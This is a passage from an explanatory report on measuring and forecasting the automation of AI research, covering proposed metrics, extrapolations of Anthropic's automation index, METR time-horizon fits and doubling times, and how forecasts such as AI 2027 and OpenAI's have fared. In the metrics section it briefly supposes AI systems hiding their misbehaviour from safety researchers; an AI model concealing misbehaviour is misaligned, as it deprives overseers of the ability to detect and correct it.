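### Measures of the effect

Much of the uncertainty about AI research comes from missing data that companies could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To find out whether labour or computing power is the bottleneck, they suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,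 with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. If doubling the researchers would barely help, more capable agents might not help much either.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a broader set of metrics. Some concern how much AI research companies have automated, and others how this affects the speed of progress and people's ability to oversee it. Chan and colleagues want several metrics used together because no single one tracks any of these things perfectly. The ones most relevant to the speed of research differ in how much work they take:

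| Metric | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparisons of people with and without AI | how much AI changes the results of the same work | takes much more effort than a survey |
| Staff surveys | how much faster people think they work | people misjudge their own speed |
| Researchers' use of their time | which tasks still depend on people | requires detailed time records |
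| Number of researchers | whether a company needs fewer people for the same progress | hiring also depends on budgets and plans |
| Distribution of computing power | how much goes to experiments, training and agents | measures an input, not a result |
| Capital share of research spending | whether spending is shifting from staff to such things as processors | prices and wages also affect it |

Time records would be particularly useful because, unlike an index of how many tasks AI leads, they supply the numbers needed to apply Amdahl's law. Suppose completing an experiment used to take a researcher 50 hours of coding, 30 of planning and 20 of analysis. With agents, it takes 5 hours of coding, 30 of planning, 20 of analysis and 10 of checking the agents' work. The total falls from 100 hours to 65, a labour speed-up of about 1.5. Planning now takes 46% of the researcher's time, up from 30%,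 and faster coding could save at most another 5 hours.

Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies measure safety research separately from capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. An average speed-up of 2 could mean that capabilities research became three times faster while safety research barely sped up. If companies consider some data too sensitive to publish, such as how they divide their computing power, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting it confidentially to governments, possibly combined into figures for the whole industry.

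## Forecasting with levels and how the forecasts have fared

Many people have forecast when AI will reach particular levels and when the discoveries they expect to follow will happen, even though the data on what limits research are very incomplete. Enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts against what happened.

### What a level needs before it can carry a forecast

Outsiders have to be able to check whether a system has reached the level. OpenAI's "Innovators" level does not meet this requirement because it can be read in two ways, and AI had reached it by 2021 on one reading and years later on the other. Wording matters more as the forecast date gets closer. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. In April 2026 she expected AI research to reach adequacy, her lowest milestone,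 within a couple of years, and thought parity could follow a couple of years later. Her answer to "When will AI automate AI research?" could therefore be about 2028 or about 2030, depending on which milestone the questioner meant.

Forecasters also need a quantity that changes before a system reaches the level. Anthropic's index has no such quantity for full autonomy. None of the measured work was at AL5 in August 2026, so there is no trend to extend. The share at AL4 changes, but nobody knows what it would be shortly before work starts to reach AL5.

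Finally, forecasting requires evidence that links the level to the outcome. Doctors can use blood pressure to predict strokes because researchers measured many people's blood pressure and then counted how many had strokes. Nobody has followed many laboratories as their AI systems moved up a scale and recorded how much faster discoveries came.

### Extending Anthropic's index

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's measured AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Suppose the February figure was exactly 1% and a forecaster wants to know when the share will reach 90%. The answer depends on the shape of the curve:

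| Curve through the two points | What it assumes | Date it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | the share rises by 4.2 percentage points a month | November 2027 |
| Logistic, or S-shaped | the odds that Claude leads a piece of work grow 1.8 times a month | January 2027 |
| Exponential | the share grows 1.7 times a month | October 2026 |

The logistic curve uses the odds, which are the share that Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't. The odds rose from 1/99 to 26/74 in six months, a 35-fold increase. A 90% share means odds of 9. Reaching that would require another 26-fold increase, which would take about five and a half months at the same rate.

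All three curves fit the two points perfectly, so the points give no reason to prefer one of them. The exponential has to be wrong eventually, because it passes 100% about a week after it reaches 90%. The logistic curve levels off more believably, but this version assumes that Claude can eventually lead all the work. If Claude could never lead more than 60%, the curve would never reach 90%. Lowering the February figure from 1% to 0.1% also moves the logistic curve's date from January 2027 to November 2026, but hardly changes the straight line's date.

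A forecaster with more data points could test which curve predicts best. Epoch AI did this for its four measures of AI capability by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with faster progress on the second. Anthropic could fit curves to its index up to May 2026 and see which came closest to the values for June, July and August. It has the earlier values, since Campbell reports that Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025.

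Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, but coverage in mid-October still gave the August value. METR's assessment gives some indirect evidence about the months since August. If the exponential curve were right, Claude would have been leading almost all of the work by late October. Infobae reports that METR worked at Anthropic until 29 October and that people there told METR that AI was contributing mainly as an assistant. That makes the exponential look too fast, but it doesn't rule the curve out, because AL4 also involves human supervision.

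Some forecasters have used the index anyway. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. The straight-line extrapolation gives a similar first date, with Claude leading 68% of the work in June 2027. The second date needs an extra assumption, because even if Claude led 100% of the work, people would still supervise and approve everything.

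The index also depends on what companies and governments decide to do. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinate to slow down. Since the index covers only AI research, its three dates are not forecasts for chemistry or medicine.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon is better suited to extrapolation because it has a unit, unlike the automation levels.

One of METR's tasks, which Understanding AI describes, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. It took programmers about eight hours. METR fits a curve to an AI system's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple way to write the curve is:

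p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR found a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for the model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These give b = ln 4/ln(289/27), or about 0.58. On this curve, the model would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. For a 90% success rate, a user would have to keep to tasks of about 7 minutes.

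The choice of success rate can therefore move a forecast by more than a year, even with the same data and trend. If "does a day's work" means completing eight-hour tasks, and the 50% and 80% horizons both double every four months from Opus 4.5's values, AI would reach 50% success on these tasks after about 3 months and 80% after about 17.

The measurements are also uncertain. The top of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited test data. The Decoder mentions a criticism that the test covers only 14 samples.

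### Doubling times

GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that took people about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, could complete tasks that took them about three hours. That is a 5,400-fold increase, or between 12 and 13 doublings in six and a half years, about one every six months.

METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. It noted at the time that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this rested on six data points. In January 2026, METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. It now estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the horizons of some recent models by up to 20%.

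These doubling times lead to quite different forecasts. The last column here shows how long AI would take to get from a 50% horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 24 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 14 months |
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

Epoch AI finds a smaller change in the trend. It estimates that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Growth in the best scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index increased more, by 90% starting in April 2024.

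People also disagree about whether the trend will slow or speed up. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and the post argues that this can't continue at the same rate once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports the opposite expectation, that the doubling time will shrink, because a system that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish a several-week task may already have most of what it needs for a several-month one.

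This second argument is plausible for tasks that are long because they have many similar steps. It is weaker for research, where a longer project often needs a better question as well as more steps. The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days but settled on a direction within the first ten hours and never substantially changed it.

### Running out of tasks

METR's tasks are now too short to test these predictions. According to Anthropic, METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. A forecaster can't fit a trend to a lower bound, because models with horizons of 17 and 100 hours could get the same result.

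*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that tasks become more expensive to build and validate as they get longer. If METR wanted 20 month-long tasks and timed three people on each, it would need 60 months of skilled work, or five years' salary, before any AI system tried a task. If organising this took a year and time horizons doubled every four months, horizons would be eight times as long by the time the tasks were ready.

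METR's tasks can't distinguish a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, which is a problem for forecasts that relied on the trend in time horizons. According to Epoch AI, the scenario *AI 2027* extrapolated time horizons to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder". That milestone is now close enough that the difference between 20 and 200 hours would greatly affect the estimated date.

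### Converting faster staff into faster progress

Even with a perfect forecast of what AI can do, forecasters would still have to estimate how those capabilities will affect the pace of research, and published estimates of this differ widely.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company thought that doubling overall progress in this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If Anthropic's figure refers to how much faster employees work, they would have to work about 40 times as fast to double progress. Redwood Research guesses that around 5 times as fast would be enough, and it understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8.

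Suppose staff really were working four times as fast in March 2026 and that this factor doubles every six months. The pace of progress would then double in May 2026 by Redwood Research's conversion, in September 2026 by the AI Futures Project's, and in November 2027 by Anthropic's. Forecasters who agree on what AI systems can do could therefore still disagree by 18 months about when research speeds up.

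Later evidence counts somewhat against the highest figure. By October, Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about 12, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If the staff were right and AI caused most of the acceleration, progress doubled well before anyone worked 40 times as fast. But METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. With only two uncertain numbers, both about one company, we can't tell whether the true conversion is closer to 5 or to 12.

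There is even less evidence for other sciences. For example, a forecaster would have to guess how chemists' productivity translates into the rate of new drugs.

### OpenAI's dates for discoveries

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". That November, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of systems capable of more significant ones in "2028 and beyond". Some accounts shorten this to "by 2028", which makes the open-ended forecast look like a deadline.

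The forecasts for 2026 have come true, at least in mathematics. The best evidence is *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which GPT-6 Astra solved open problems that a mathematician had selected in advance, and a computer checked the proofs. Such a result clearly counts as a very small discovery, whether or not one accepts OpenAI's larger claims.

But these forecasts were easy to get right, because AI had already found faster ways to multiply matrices in 2025, which arguably met both conditions. Predicting that something will be possible next year isn't very informative if it is already possible. Neither forecast specified how many insights AI would have, in which fields, or how often it would fail. Altman also didn't give a probability for "likely", so nobody can tell whether he was well calibrated or too cautious.

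OpenAI's forecast for larger discoveries may have been too late. If mathematicians accept its proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations or the Unique Games Conjecture, AI will have made significant discoveries about two years before 2028. The forecast would not strictly have been wrong, because OpenAI never wrote that such systems couldn't arrive earlier, but someone who planned around it would have been surprised. If the proofs fail, the forecast will stay open for a long time, because "and beyond" has no end date.

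OpenAI's target of an automated research intern was more precise, and by its own assessment OpenAI met it. None of these forecasts was about the pace of scientific progress. OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 would still be correct if AI made a hundred small discoveries a year in mathematics while new medicines arrived no faster than before.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gives numbers and dates. The AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

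The scenario appeared in April 2025, and its superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 23 months become 35, which moves the date to about March 2028. This adjustment is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so an early delay would also postpone the acceleration.

At the end of 2025, the group introduced a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. In April 2026, it moved its forecast dates earlier. By then it assumed that time horizons were doubling about every four months.

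Then in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Zvi judged that a doubling of progress had come several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Progress was thus behind the scenario on one set of measures and ahead of it on another. These findings may be compatible, because the 65% covers 2025, while METR looked at one company up to October 2026. *AI 2027* also predicts how much AI will speed up research, whereas METR's factor of 1.9 includes everything that made Anthropic faster. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which is METR's best guess, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, so AI contributed a factor of 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6.

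Other forecasters had expected less. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. About six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. These forecasts look too low if METR is right, but METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast could still turn out to have been close.

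### Experts and crowds

Larger groups of forecasters have mostly given later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

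The institute also finds that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than the experts give, but we can't tell from this how much earlier. An expert whose forecast of next year's mathematics scores was too low may have underestimated how fast AI improves at everything, or may have been wrong only about tests that AI companies find easy to train for and right that the last few occupations will take decades.

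Forecast dates on Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, have moved later despite the faster benchmark progress. At the end of 2024, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031. In July 2026, it was October 2032. The July 2026 median for "weakly general AI", a less demanding question, was August 2028.

The Metaculus question about general AI requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car from its parts. A forecaster who became more optimistic about AI in mathematics but more pessimistic about robots could therefore move the date later. So a shift in the date, in either direction, isn't good evidence that people have changed how much progress they expect in research.

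### Why an extreme acceleration may be hard to see coming

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on how far AI might automate AI research. Forecasters, policy experts and researchers from leading AI companies took part. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or plateau, and that new data might not settle the disagreement. An extreme acceleration may therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

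Participants tended to talk past each other because they had different models of how automation works:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. The productivity gain goes from 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold.
- **Fizzle:** AI also does more and more of the research, but new ideas become too hard to find for the improvements to keep compounding.
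- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some activities, such as writing code, while others hold back the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain central even if research becomes very fast.

An explosion and a fizzle can look almost the same at the start. Suppose AI speeds up research by 10% in the first round of improvement. In an explosion, each later gain is 1.3 times as large as the one before, and in a fizzle it is 0.6 times as large. After two rounds, research is 1.24 times as fast in the explosion and 1.17 times as fast in the fizzle. METR could not have distinguished these, because even with unusually good access to Anthropic's data, its reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. After five rounds the factors are 2.3 and 1.25, which are much easier to tell apart, but by then the explosion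 is well under way.

The disagreement is also hard to resolve because each side can explain away the evidence against it. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI systems that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software and predict that AI would soon catch up. Evidence of progress can also be read both ways. If AI automates half of a company's research tasks, optimists expect it to speed up work on the other half. Sceptics reply that AI did the first half early because those tasks were easy to describe and check, so rapid progress only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

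Both positions are reasonable, so it would help if people committed to predictions in advance. A sceptic could name a task that AI will still be unable to do in a year, and an optimist could name a date by which they would change their mind if progress had not accelerated.

### A ladder with little data at the top

Toner and colleagues also propose a ladder of AI research tasks that rises roughly in difficulty from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. AI can't fully automate AI research until it can do the tasks at the top, and there may be little sign of progress on those until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy when they wrote the CSET report. Tests such as InnovationEval have since begun to cover ideas, but strategy remains largely untested.

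Forecasters could time how long AI takes to move from one level to the next. If it took three years to get from engineering to experiments and one year to get from experiments to ideas, the last step might be short too. These times are some evidence, but the levels are ordered without known distances between them, so the last step could be much larger than the others. The levels also overlap. Toner and colleagues note that designing a new software system can take more sophistication than running a simple experiment.

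Benchmarks can give early warning because a system has to be able to do a task before anyone uses it for that task, but they leave out the conditions of real work. Companies' internal records describe real work, but they arrive late and companies may not share them. Outsiders can partly observe hiring, but it too could be slow to change. A company might hand most of its research to AI while keeping its staff, and a forecaster watching job advertisements would miss the change.

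Events at Anthropic support the warning about detection. METR concluded in November that the company's mid-July models might already have crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research. This public finding came almost four months after the possible crossing, even though the company was looking for it and had invited outsiders in. Anthropic later declared that it had met the threshold, but the declaration was partly a forecast and gave no date or size that outsiders could check.

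### From AI research to other sciences

The workshop participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies if AI research became highly automated. Some thought it obvious that a system that could do AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected it to need costly data and adaptation for each new field.

Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two questions. The first is how many examples a system needs to learn a new task. A system that can learn a laboratory technique from ten examples could be useful to biologists soon after it is useful to programmers, while one that needs a million couldn't be useful to them until someone had collected those examples. The second is how much a field depends on trial and error, in which scientists need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Simulations and robotic laboratories could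 shorten this process, but nobody yet knows how well they will work in different fields.

Depending on the answers, other sciences could speed up almost as soon as AI research does, or only after a long delay. Forecasters could narrow the range by tracking whether new models need fewer examples to learn unfamiliar tasks, and whether skills they learn in simulation carry over to real experiments. Both measures are more relevant to a biologist than the share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads.
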